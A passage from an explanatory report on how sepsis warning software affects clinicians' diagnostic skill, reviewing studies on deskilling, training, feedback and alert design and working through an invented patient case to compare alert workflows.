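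### How much of this applies to sepsis?

Colonoscopy software is the closest comparison, because it also draws a clinician's attention to something they might have missed. In colonoscopy the search is visual and short, and an endoscopist who overlooks an adenoma may not get another chance to find it for years. Sepsis develops over hours, during which nurses take new measurements, blood results arrive and relatives raise concerns. A doctor who has become less watchful may therefore still recognise sepsis, but later. A sepsis study would have to measure delays as well as missed cases.

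An endoscopist who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, whereas a patient with untreated sepsis often gets visibly worse within a day. This may help doctors notice that their judgement has declined, provided they are still looking after the patient and somebody eventually makes the diagnosis.

Sepsis warning systems and endoscopy AI both run continuously, but sepsis alerts are less a part of the doctor's work. An endoscopist using AI watches a screen on which marks can appear at any moment, whereas Epic's model flagged only 14% of stays in the Boston hospitals. For the other patients, doctors had to assess the possibility of sepsis with nothing from the system except the absence of an alert. This gives them more unaided practice, unless they treat a missing alert as a reason not to check for sepsis.

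The accuracy of the alerts also matters. An endoscopist can often dismiss a false mark by looking at it, but ruling out a false sepsis alert may take several minutes and a blood test. When only one flagged patient in seven has sepsis, doctors have good reason not to depend on the alerts, so we would expect such a system to cause less deskilling than an accurate one. A future system with few false alerts and high sensitivity would be more like an autopilot, which would make the aviation evidence more relevant.

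If the Polish decline was real, a drop in attention or effort is a more plausible cause than lack of practice. The endoscopists still did almost half of their examinations without AI in the second period, and skills rarely fade within three months in people who use them every week. The same drop could happen quickly in doctors who get used to sepsis alerts, even those who see plenty of septic patients. It might also reverse quickly after the alerts stopped, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest for colonoscopy. But in an unplanned outage, doctors would be working without alerts before they had time to readjust.

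## Can a warning system teach doctors to recognise sepsis?

The endoscopists in the Polish study averaged more than 27 years of experience, so they had already developed their skills. A junior doctor whose hospital has always had sepsis alerts may never learn to recognise sepsis without them. This failure to learn something in training because a tool did the work is called never-skilling. A trainee could also learn the tool's errors as if they were sound practice, which is called mis-skilling. But a system that tells doctors when they have overlooked something might teach them to notice it. Researchers haven't yet shown that any sepsis system does this.

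Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, explains never-skilling in terms of illness scripts, doctors' mental pictures of how a disease presents and differs from similar ones. Doctors build these scripts by thinking of possible diagnoses and working out which fits. If software supplies the answer first, the script may not form. This can also happen to senior doctors when they meet a presentation they have rarely seen.

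In a single test without alerts, a doctor who had lost the ability to recognise sepsis might do as badly as one who had never learned it. Greengrass predicts that the doctor who had lost the skill would relearn it faster than the other would learn it. If so, experienced doctors might need only some practice to recover after a hospital lost its alerts, while doctors who had trained with alerts would need to learn from the beginning.

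Sepsis alerts could cause mis-skilling by teaching trainees the wrong lessons. Version 2 of Epic's model seems weaker on infections that begin in hospital, so a trainee who learned what sepsis looks like mainly from flagged patients might not think of it when someone becomes confused five days after an operation. A trainee might also learn that a patient without an alert is safe. Unlike experienced doctors, trainees can't check these lessons against what they saw before the alerts arrived.

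### The argument that learning needs struggle

In May 2026, Keren, Desai and West, of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, published a Viewpoint in *JAMA* called *No Struggle, No Mastery*. Desai explained its reasoning to Joseph on the podcast *Designing for Health*. He said that doctors never really learn a problem unless they work through it themselves. They also need to see many patients to develop an instinct for the one who doesn't fit the pattern. With asthma, for example, the hard part is recognising when a wheezing child has something else. Finally, he said, doctors need a habit of asking whether they might be wrong, and they may not develop it if software always gives them the list of possible diagnoses.

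The asthma example applies well to sepsis. Once a doctor has sepsis in mind, a fever and a falling blood pressure are easy to interpret. It is harder to realise that a patient flagged for sepsis has a clot in the lung instead, or that a drowsy old man with a normal temperature is septic.

Trainees need feedback as well as struggle, because one who struggles with a diagnosis and never hears the outcome may make the same mistake again. Joseph recalled that as a resident, a doctor in specialist training, he had to write down what he thought was happening, and then a series of more senior doctors assessed it.

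The Viewpoint suggests several remedies, including having trainees commit to an answer before they see the software's and keeping AI out of some areas of training. Desai acknowledged that no evidence yet shows these are the best methods.

### Evidence from other kinds of training

There is also little evidence for the argument itself. In *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education*, Cottingham (2026) reports that there are few data on these risks and that studies often seem to contradict each other. Greengrass cites a school mathematics experiment in which pupils with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse once they lost it, and notes that nobody has established the same effect for clinical decision support.

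*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) discusses two studies of medical students. In one, a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues, 111 students who had not started clinical training answered 25 exam questions about patients. Some worked alone, some saw correct explanations from a language model, and some saw plausible but wrong ones. The correct explanations did not improve accuracy, and the wrong ones reduced it. Students who saw the wrong explanations also tended to be confident whether or not their answers were right. Mis-skilling could begin this way, but the trial tested students while they had the model's help, so it measured automation bias and not what they had learned.

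Xin and colleagues followed 372 senior students through 12 months of hospital rotations, in which they used AI tools under the supervision of experienced clinicians. Students who used the tools more later reported understanding AI better, and students who reported this also tended to score higher for critical thinking. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision and active work on real cases may explain why this result is more encouraging. However, the students rated themselves, and someone who relies on software may be a poor judge of their own critical thinking.

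A more direct test comes from dentistry. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students*, Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues (2026) randomised 82 students to an hour's training in reading X-rays for tooth decay, with or without AI markings. On a test without AI a day later, the two groups had nearly the same average score, 27.7 and 27.4 out of 60. But both had scored slightly higher before the training (30.0 and 28.8). Since neither group seems to have learned much, we can't tell from this study whether AI helps or hinders learning.

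Colonoscopy research offers some support for the view that doctors can learn from AI. The inexperienced endoscopists in the Norwegian trial kept part of their gain after they stopped using AI, though extra practice may explain this. The AAMC article describes a Danish study with the opposite pattern, in which AI raised detection among experienced endoscopists but not significantly among inexperienced ones.

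Software can also work as a deliberate teaching aid. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with diagnostic software averaged 52 points afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. With only 12 people in three groups, the exact scores are unreliable. The residents also had time set aside for learning, whereas a doctor who gets a sepsis alert has to treat a patient.

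Educators disagree about when to introduce AI. Nan Liu, a Duke-NUS researcher whom Cottingham interviewed, wants students to show that they can reason independently before they use it as a clinical tool. The University of Cincinnati uses AI-based exercises from the first year. Liu's approach would be difficult to apply to sepsis alerts, because a hospital that believes its alerts save lives could hardly hide them from junior doctors unless a senior colleague was watching the alerts instead.

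### Lessons attached to an alert

Hospitals could try to teach staff through the alert itself. *Lessons Learned from Sepsis Microlearning Intervention* (Osegueda, Webber and Mehta, 2025) describes one attempt at a large academic health system in Minnesota, where staff still often failed to follow recommended practice after several efforts to improve sepsis care. The team built short lessons into the health record and offered them to nurses through an alert, then tested this in a stepped-wedge trial that randomised groups of nursing units.

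The alert fired more than 30,000 times, but staff viewed the lessons only 30 times. The delay before patients received antibiotics did not fall. It differed by 0.71 hours between periods with and without the lessons, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49).

The trial is strong evidence against delivering lessons this way, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the lessons worked, because hardly anyone opened them. Osegueda and colleagues still think the content addressed important gaps in knowledge and blame the disruptive alerts. That seems right, because a nurse who has just received a warning about a patient has good reason to go to the patient instead of opening a lesson. The participants were nurses, and doctors might respond differently, although they face the same competing demands.

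Even a nurse who did read a lesson at that moment could learn from it only about sepsis in general. They couldn't learn whether their impression of this patient was right, because nobody would know yet.

### Feedback from a language model

*Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) describes a trial in San Diego that gave doctors feedback on patients they had already treated. The trial ran from December 2024 to July 2025 and included all 66 attending (fully qualified) physicians who regularly worked in two emergency departments. The researchers randomised physicians rather than patients, so each physician got the same kind of feedback throughout.

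For one group, a language model checked each patient's record at discharge to determine whether the care had complied with SEP-1. This treatment bundle is a set of steps with deadlines, including a lactate test, blood cultures, antibiotics and, for some patients, a large volume of intravenous fluid. The physician then received the result, with advice where necessary. The other group received the usual feedback, which covered only a small sample of cases, according to a summary of the trial on Syfrah.

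| | Usual feedback | Feedback from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients counted | 121 | 180 |
| Care complied with SEP-1 | 70.1% | 82.9% |
| Required fluids not completed | 13.2% | 1.7% |

Compliance was 13.0 percentage points higher with the model's feedback, after adjustment for differences between physicians (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4). Intensive care admissions and deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly, but 301 patients are far too few to show an effect on deaths.

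The trial measured compliance and did not report whether physicians suspected sepsis earlier or missed fewer cases. Compliance can partly reflect recognition, because a physician who suspects sepsis late may miss the deadline for antibiotics. But the largest improvement, 11.5 points, was in the fluid requirement, and it was nearly as large as the difference in overall compliance. Boussina and colleagues note that this item is sensitive to documentation, so some physicians may have improved their notes more than their treatment.

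Two physicians who appraised the trial for McMaster University's KT+ service raised further problems. The physicians in the trial knew which group they were in. One appraiser suspected this had influenced which patients they selected, since one group had 180 patients and the other 121. If physicians who expected feedback recorded sepsis more readily, the two sets of patients may not be comparable.

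Still, the trial suggests that prompt, personal feedback can change what doctors do. Co-author Karandeep Singh says in the university's announcement that the feedback reaches care teams "in the most teachable moment" (UC San Diego Health, 2026). But the physicians were learning to meet a checklist, and a doctor can meet it for every patient they suspect of having sepsis while still failing to recognise it in others.

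### Practising on simulated patients

Simulation lets trainees practise on cases whose diagnosis the teacher already knows. *Evaluation of computer based training and high fidelity simulation* tested nurses two weeks before a sepsis course, immediately after it and 90 days later. Partial eta squared was 0.30 for the improvement in knowledge, so the timing of the test accounted for about 30% of the variation in scores that other factors didn't explain. It was 0.25 for confidence in recognising sepsis early. Both effects are large by convention, since they exceed about 0.14. Nurses also screened patients for sepsis more reliably after the course. But these effect sizes combine all three tests, so they don't show how much of the gain lasted 90 days. The researchers recommend follow-up training to retain it.

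Gains in knowledge can fade within months. *The Effect of a Sepsis Interprofessional Education Using Virtual Patient Telesimulation* reports that medical students' average score on a sepsis knowledge test rose from 12.26 to 13.56 after an online simulation, about two thirds of a standard deviation. Two months later they had lost almost all of that gain, averaging 12.38. Nursing students retained more improvement, averaging 10.16 at two months compared with 9.21 at the start. Only a quarter of the medical students and a third of the nursing students took the last test. If the most motivated students were more likely to take it, the true loss was probably larger.

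Refresher sessions may help. In *Impact of a 3-Month Recall Using High-Fidelity Simulation or Screen-Based Simulation*, a trial of newborn resuscitation, junior doctors who had a refresher after three months retained more at six months. But resuscitation follows a set sequence, so the best interval for practising sepsis recognition could differ.

Most of these studies measured knowledge or confidence, not the ability to spot a sick patient. *Virtual Reality Versus In-Person Simulation of Sepsis for Medical Students* tested recognition in 32 students who had already practised once or twice. Twenty-two recognised septic shock, but only six recognised that the patient needed critical care. Students who trained in virtual reality and those who trained in person did not differ significantly in recognising shock. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the practice helped.

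There is some evidence that sepsis training changes real care. *Sepsis assessment and management in critically Ill adults*, a systematic review, describes a 15-minute teaching session for emergency nurses that shortened the average time to order a set of sepsis tests and treatments by 33 minutes. *Impact of a Multidisciplinary Sepsis Initiative on Knowledge and Behavior* found that staff at a children's hospital who suspected sepsis hesitated less often after an awareness campaign and practice drills. This is useful if their suspicions are right, but it would lead to more unnecessary antibiotics for patients without sepsis.

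Trainees at a sepsis session probably expect the patient to have sepsis, so they practise treating it more than recognising it. Greengrass cites research showing that people learn to tell similar categories apart by seeing them side by side. A better exercise would therefore mix septic patients with others who have heart failure, a clot in the lung or a drug reaction, without telling trainees that the session was about sepsis.

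### What feedback has to contain

Suppose Mrs Hale's doctor had attributed her fast breathing to anxiety at twenty past two. The doctor could learn of the mistake the next day from a message that set the original note beside the final diagnosis of pneumonia and sepsis, but not from a message that Mrs Hale's fluids complied with SEP-1.

Greengrass points out that doctors reflecting on a case can use only the reasoning they manage to reconstruct from memory. The hospital therefore needs a record of the doctor's judgement from before the alert. A supervisor can then use that record as Hill describes in *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, by asking what the evidence was on each side, where the trainee and the software disagreed, and which of them was right.

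The final diagnosis should not depend on the alert or on whether the doctor ordered antibiotics, or the feedback will repeat the errors it is meant to correct. Somebody has to read the whole record and should say how certain the diagnosis is, because no test is definitive. Language models might make this review affordable. The San Diego model's verdicts matched those of expert reviewers 92% of the time, but they were about whether care had complied with SEP-1, not whether the patient had sepsis. At that rate, about one verdict in twelve would differ from the expert's, and a trainee might be unable to tell which.

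Feedback also has to cover patients the system missed. In this invented example, a junior doctor has seen 20 patients with sepsis:

| | Doctor suspected sepsis unprompted | Doctor did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 14 | 6 | 20 |

If the hospital gave feedback only on flagged patients, the doctor would seem to have recognised 10 of 12 cases, or 83%. The true figure is 14 of 20, or 70%, and the doctor would never hear about four of the six missed cases. To find those four, reviewers could look at patients who went to intensive care, died or came back soon after going home. The doctor should also hear about patients they wrongly suspected of having sepsis, or they may learn to suspect it too often.

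TREWS already provides part of what this requires, because clinicians record whether they agree with each alert. A hospital could later tell them which patients had sepsis. But clinicians record their judgement after seeing the alert, and they record nothing about patients who never trigger one.

Real cases may also be too few to teach much by themselves. The 66 San Diego physicians averaged fewer than five counted patients each in nearly seven months. Desai says trainees at his hospital used record logs to work out which kinds of cases other trainees had seen, so they could look out for the missing ones. A hospital could do the same for sepsis, counting only patients the trainee assessed before any alert, and fill the gaps with simulated cases. Robert Wachter similarly suggests in the AAMC article that AI tools should periodically test or coach their users instead of only giving answers.

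Doctors will also have to be honest in what they record. Greengrass argues that they may hide their doubts if managers can use the record to judge their competence, and therefore proposes keeping the record out of appraisals and disciplinary cases. A trainee who wrote "possible sepsis" for every patient as a precaution would learn little from the comparison.

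## How can alerts be designed so that doctors keep judging for themselves?

Doctors can learn from a patient's final diagnosis only if they formed their own judgement before the alert. A hospital can make it more likely that they do so without replacing its software, for instance by changing the alert threshold or who gets the alert. Researchers have tested some of these changes in sepsis, but mainly for their effect on treatment. They haven't shown that any of them preserves doctors' ability to diagnose sepsis without alerts.

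### Thresholds and silencing windows

A higher threshold produces fewer alerts and leaves doctors to recognise more cases of sepsis themselves. The first row of this table uses results from the Boston hospitals, where the threshold was 25. The second uses invented figures for a higher threshold, a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 95%.

| Per 1,000 stays, 33 with sepsis | Septic patients flagged | Other patients flagged | Septic patients left to doctors | Time at five minutes per flag |
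|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston threshold | 20 | 120 | 13 | 12 hours |
| Stricter threshold | 13 | 48 | 20 | 5 hours |

The stricter threshold saves staff nearly seven hours and gives doctors more practice. But it also leaves seven more septic patients for doctors to notice without an alert, so it is a poor choice for a hospital whose doctors already rely on the alerts. Wong and colleagues found that the threshold that catches a given share of cases differs widely between hospitals, so each hospital has to work out these numbers from its own records. Nobody seems to have compared how different thresholds affect doctors' ability to recognize sepsis without an alert.

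Muting alerts for a set period after each one also saves time, but a long period can hide an important change, such as the fall in Mrs Hale's blood pressure. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, describes a system that scores patients for general deterioration and mutes further notifications about a patient for six hours after each page, partly to let new data accumulate before the next prediction.

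Eleven hospitals in New Jersey use more selective rules for their general deterioration alert, according to Pennic (2026) in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*. The software withholds the alert if the patient is already receiving intensive care or comfort care, or has had a rapid response call or a sepsis alert in the past six hours. This spares staff duplicate alerts, but if a doctor has wrongly dismissed the sepsis alert, it also blocks a second alert that might have revealed the mistake.

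The New Jersey hospitals are working on ways to identify patients whose scores are rising fast. A sepsis system could use a fast-rising score to end a mute early, so that a nurse who had reasonably dismissed Mrs Hale's first alert would get another when her blood pressure dropped. Ending mutes early would bring back some of the alerts they were meant to remove, and the approach appears to be untested in sepsis.

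### Who receives the alert

In San Diego and at Duke, a nurse checks the alert before the doctor hears about it, so the doctor gets fewer false alarms and, ideally, a colleague's description of the patient instead of a score. The doctor still makes the diagnosis but gets no practice at spotting patients who may have sepsis, because the software and the nurse have already done that. This also takes nurses' time. Wong and colleagues suggest bedside nurse screens or short team meetings to sort true alerts from false ones, but they didn't test either.

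Some evidence for alerting the patient's own nurses and doctors together comes from research on scores for general deterioration rather than sepsis specifically. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) covers 9,938 patients at one academic hospital, where an alert started a joint review by nurses and physicians. The study used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it. These patients are nearly alike, so a difference in their outcomes probably comes from the alert.

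The alert was associated with a fall of 10.4 percentage points in the share of patients who had a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. This is encouraging for designs that keep the patient's own team in charge. However, rapid response calls would fall whether ward staff treated patients well themselves or asked for help less often.

At Mount Sinai in New York, researchers sent deterioration alerts to some care teams and withheld them from others. Patients whose teams got the alerts were 43% more likely to have their care escalated and significantly less likely to die, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives*. But HospiMedica notes that the study, of 2,740 patients on four units, was not randomised.

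Software can also draw on what staff have already noticed. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial of a warning system based on nurses' real-time documentation, which randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% on units with the system and 0.95% on the others. What nurses write, and how often, may reflect worries that don't yet show in a patient's blood pressure. If nurses became less observant, the system's warnings would probably get worse too. The trial was not about sepsis, and the summary reports no measure of the nurses' skill.

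### Deciding before seeing the score

Designers can also make doctors commit to an answer before the software shows its own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a group of techniques that interrupt the habit of accepting advice automatically. In experiments with one-off decisions, these techniques have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026).

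*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which users often found the most effective cognitive forcing functions frustrating, complex or cumbersome. A hospital that chose an alert design by surveying its staff might therefore reject the one that best protected their judgement.

Cognitive forcing doesn't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three versions of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among participants who scored low on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. These experiments did not involve sepsis alerts.

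In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested whether the doctor or the AI should go first. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4 custom instructions for working with doctors on a diagnosis, and randomised 70 American physicians, nearly all specialising in internal medicine, to one of two workflows. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, which were not specifically about sepsis.

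In the AI-first workflow, physicians pasted the case into the system and saw its diagnoses and proposed next steps before giving their own. In the clinician-first workflow, physicians answered using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answer into the system and could revise their answer. Both groups could see a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis. Two physicians graded the answers without knowing which workflow had produced them.

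| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' first answers, before any AI | 75% | not reported separately |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | not applicable |

The 3-point difference between the workflows could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Physicians who went first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half longer after Everett and colleagues excluded six people who had not followed the instructions.

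These results support showing the AI's answer first if the only aim is a good answer today. They provide little evidence about skill, because nobody tested the physicians without the AI afterwards. The AI was also more accurate than the physicians on these cases, so its early influence usually helped. Doctors have much less reason to start from a sepsis alert that is right about one flagged patient in seven.

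The clinician-first workflow also lets researchers see how the AI changes physicians' answers, an advantage the scores don't reflect. Because physicians had recorded a first answer, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's input improved the physicians' diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The AI-first group had no earlier answers to compare, so the researchers could not detect any such harm there. A hospital needs a similar record of doctors' first judgments to know whether its alerts help or mislead them.

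The order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's first diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases but only 3% of AI-first cases. The physician's answer sometimes influenced the model even though it was instructed to disregard that answer. Sepsis models that react to doctors' orders have a similar problem. Because a second opinion is of little use if it repeats the first, the software should calculate its score without using the judgement the doctor has just recorded.

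Asking doctors for their judgement before they see an alert is harder with sepsis software than with a written case. If the software asks only when a patient's score is high, doctors can tell from the question that the score is high. It would have to ask about every patient, or about flagged patients and a random selection of others. If 140 of every 1,000 patients were flagged and the software also asked about 280 others at random, only one question in three would concern a flagged patient. At ten seconds each, those 420 questions would take 70 minutes, and asking about all 1,000 patients would take under three hours.

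The best time to ask doctors whether sepsis is likely, possible or unlikely is probably when they first examine the patient and are already writing notes. As with compulsory acknowledgements, some doctors would no doubt click an answer without thinking. Nobody appears to have tested this design in sepsis.

### Reasons and uncertainty

Hospitals often show the reasons behind alerts to make them more useful, and the clinicians whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed wanted these explanations. But *AI Watchdog* reports that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

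A sepsis alert could meet that condition if it gave reasons that staff can check at the bedside. If Mrs Hale's alert shows that her blood pressure fell from 108/64 to 96/58, a nurse can measure it again in a minute. Nobody can quickly check a list of how much each of 66 features contributed to her score. The New Jersey hospitals send their deterioration alerts as text messages that give the main reason, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Reading one reason takes seconds, but a doctor who sees only the evidence for an alert may forget to look for evidence against it. Sepsis researchers have tested explanations mainly with treatment advice, and those explanations didn't seem to help physicians catch errors.

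Uncertainty displays are meant to show doctors how much to trust a score. Two patients may both score 10, one after a full set of blood tests and the other after only a pulse and a temperature. The second score is much weaker evidence that the patient is safe. If the screen showed that the blood count was missing, the doctor would have less reason to feel reassured. The wording would need testing, because in the respiratory failure experiment a message that the model was deferring to the clinician did not prevent missed treatments.

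The software could also warn doctors about the kinds of patients for whom it is less reliable. Sivaraman and colleagues estimated from the records of 6,928 patients with probable sepsis that their model's treatment advice was better overall than what the patients' doctors had done. They found no such advantage for patients with abnormal results across several organ systems. They suggest marking complex cases on the screen and presenting the advice differently, but have not tested whether this helps.

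### A verdict or a suggestion about what to check

Zhang and colleagues designed their prototype, SepsisLab, to help doctors investigate instead of giving them a diagnosis. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network estimates the patient's risk of sepsis now and over the next four hours, and the screen shows it as a line running into the future.
2. The software fills in the missing laboratory results with many plausible values and recalculates the risk each time. If the answers vary widely, it draws a wide grey band around the line.
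3. For each missing test, it estimates how much narrower the band would be if the result were known. It then lists the five most informative tests.
4. The clinician can click on a test to see how the line and band would be likely to change, before deciding whether to order it.

In an invented example, the software puts Mrs Hale's risk at 30%, with a range of 10% to 60%. It estimates that a lactate result would narrow the range to between 20% and 45%, and a white cell count only to between 12% and 55%. It therefore lists lactate above the white cell count, because it ranks tests by how much they would narrow the range, whether they raise or lower the estimated risk.

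Zhang and colleagues tested the method on stored patient records. With all laboratory results hidden, the network had an AUROC of 0.79. Adding only the 9.6% of results that the software selected as most useful raised the AUROC to 0.89, close to the 0.90 it reached with every result.

The six clinicians from the original interviews then tried the prototype on ten patients' records, in sessions of about half an hour. All six liked the projected risk and the suggested tests, and said they would use the suggestions. The nurse thought a recommended test would be more useful than the existing sepsis alert. Some participants worried that the more complex model might be unreliable, and one warned against showing too much at once.

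This is weak evidence that the design works. The researchers built the prototype around these same clinicians' complaints and did not measure whether it made diagnoses faster or more accurate. Clinicians can also like a tool that does not protect their judgement, as the research on cognitive forcing shows. One physician said that if the model needed certain results, "I will order those labs", but a doctor who did this every time would be leaving the choice of tests to the software.

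The test that most reduces the software's uncertainty may also differ from the one the doctor needs. Lactate can rise in heart failure as well as in sepsis, so a high result might raise Mrs Hale's score without distinguishing between the two. Listening to her chest or scanning her heart might show which she has, but SepsisLab recommends only laboratory tests, which require extra blood samples and processing time.

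The 2026 experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues is another reason for caution about replacing a single recommendation with several options. Physicians chose a top-rated treatment in 56.3% of decisions when the software recommended one treatment, 47.9% when it listed two or three to consider, and 42.9% when it listed a few to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the lists to make physicians reason more independently, but found the opposite. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the list of treatments to avoid was statistically significant, and no format did significantly better than no advice.

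Physicians who saw a list of options tended to choose from it whether the list was good or bad. One called it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Sivaraman and colleagues think the lists took more effort to understand and drew attention away from the patient. They recommend showing the simplest advice first and letting doctors open the rest. For SepsisLab, that might mean suggesting one test and hiding the other four. But the experiment was about treatment, so the result may not hold for recognising sepsis.

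University of Maryland, Baltimore's *UMMS Sepsis Early Prediction Score (SEPSys) and RESCUE Score Combined Clinical Trial* is testing a more modest kind of prompt, which shows staff a patient's risk of developing sepsis or deteriorating in the next four hours. The trial's main outcome is how soon staff measure vital signs after a score rises. Syfrah lists a start date of February 2026 and a target of 150,000 participants, with recruitment still under way. The trial may show that displayed scores prompt staff to look at patients again, but its main outcome can't show whether they look less often at patients whose scores stay low.

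### Calling a team automatically

In some hospitals, the software summons a rapid response team instead of asking the bedside doctor to judge first. These teams are critical care staff who come to patients getting worse on ordinary wards. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* explains that when hospitals fail to rescue a patient, the usual problem is that they relied on one person at the bedside to raise the alarm. An automatic call provides a second route to help if that person misses the signs.

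Nahass and colleagues studied this approach at the New Jersey hospitals with the Epic Deterioration Index, a score for general deterioration. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the health system chose to alert the rapid response team instead of the attending doctor or bedside nurse to reduce administrative work and avoid delays. The software texts the team when a patient's score reaches the highest of three bands, which starts at about 60.

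Mortality among the study's 23,132 high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the change, according to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), the health system that runs the hospitals. The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

Pennic writes that the study "proved" the approach reduced mortality, but it compared patients before and after a change, so other differences between the two periods could explain some of the result. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, more carefully describes an association. The odds of death fell by 24% before adjustment for differences in risk and by 18% after it. If the additional team visits alone explained the adjusted result, about one in four of them would have had to save a life, which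 is hard to believe, although some patients who would have seen the team anyway probably saw it sooner. RWJBarnabas Health credits a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and automatic calls.

*Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, an earlier study, found a less certain benefit. Mortality among patients who triggered a notification was 22.0% in the control period and 17.3% with the system, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.122). Patients received antibiotics after 60.5% of notifications with the system, compared with 47.4% before. The increase may include patients who needed antibiotics and would otherwise have gone without, but in sepsis it can also mean overtreatment.

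Automatic calls can also replace some of the calls that ward doctors used to make, as happened at a hospital studied retrospectively in *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records*. The doctors there had fewer occasions to decide for themselves that a patient needed help. This doesn't show that they had lost any skill, because they may have been about to call when the software did. But the second route to help is then less of a safeguard, since it adds protection only while people at the bedside keep looking.

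Sepsis alerts at the thresholds hospitals use now would require much more staff time. If three people spent 15 minutes with each of the 140 patients per 1,000 whom the Boston system flagged, the visits would take 105 hours of staff time, about 90 of them on patients without sepsis. A hospital would need a higher threshold or a nurse to check the alerts first.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* describes a less drastic design, in which alerts invited clinicians to review patients but didn't require them to. Clinicians reassessed or treated 1,409 of 2,906 flagged patients within a day, and 1.06% of those had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 2.07% of the other flagged patients. But clinicians chose whom to review, so this comparison has the same weakness as the comparison of prompt and late responders to TREWS.

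### One alert in two designs

Suppose Mrs Hale's doctor examines her at 2:20 and decides she has a chest infection but not sepsis. At 3:45 her blood pressure falls and her score reaches 31. The table shows her case under two alert designs, one that calls the hospital's sepsis team automatically and one that asks the doctor to judge first. The times are invented, and the second design has not been tested in sepsis.

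| Time | Automatic team | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | The doctor examines her and writes ordinary notes. | The doctor examines her and also marks sepsis as "unlikely". |
| 3.45 | The software texts the sepsis team. | The software tells the doctor that her blood pressure has fallen and asks for a new assessment, without showing the score. |
| 3.55 | The team examines her and diagnoses sepsis. | The doctor examines her again, marks sepsis as "likely" and then sees the score. If the doctor has not responded, the software calls the team. |
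| 4.05 | She receives antibiotics. | She receives antibiotics. If the software had to call the team, she receives them at 4.15. |

If her doctor responds promptly, Mrs Hale gets antibiotics at the same time in both designs. In the first, the doctor may be with another patient and may not learn what happened until the team has finished. In the second, the doctor has reconsidered the diagnosis and can compare both assessments with the outcome. Only the assessment at twenty past two tests whether the doctor can recognise sepsis unprompted, because the message about her blood pressure is a prompt even without a score.

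If the doctor doesn't respond, the second design delays the patient's treatment by ten minutes. Dutta and colleagues cite a 4% increase in mortality per hour of delay. If that increase is relative, caused by the delay and spread evenly over the hour, ten minutes would raise mortality by about 0.7% in relative terms. That is one more death for every 1,500 patients delayed if their risk of death is 10%, and one for every 375 in septic shock, where the risk is 40%. The true figures could be much lower or higher, but a hospital would be accepting this risk for a benefit to doctors' skill that nobody has measured.

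The delay is not defensible for a patient who may be in shock. The treatment guideline calls for antibiotics immediately, so the software should alert the doctor and the team together and leave out any questions. A simple rule, such as a very low blood pressure or a high lactate level, could identify many of these patients. It would miss those whose measurements nobody had yet entered, so bedside staff must also be able to call the team at any time.

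For most other patients, a hospital can ask doctors what they think at the first examination, without holding back an alert. This doesn't work when the alert fires before any doctor has seen the patient. If there is no sign of shock, the guideline allows up to three hours to investigate possible sepsis, so a doctor could spend a few minutes examining the patient before looking at the score. The hospital would still need a firm time limit, after which the software would show the full alert to everyone responsible for the patient.

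## What should hospitals and regulators check?

Hospitals can best measure a warning system's accuracy, and their doctors' unaided skill, before the alerts go live. Afterwards, the alerts influence which patients doctors test and treat, and switching them off to measure without that influence may put patients at risk. Wong and colleagues write that running both versions of Epic's model in silent mode would have been ideal, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care.

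### Before the alerts go live

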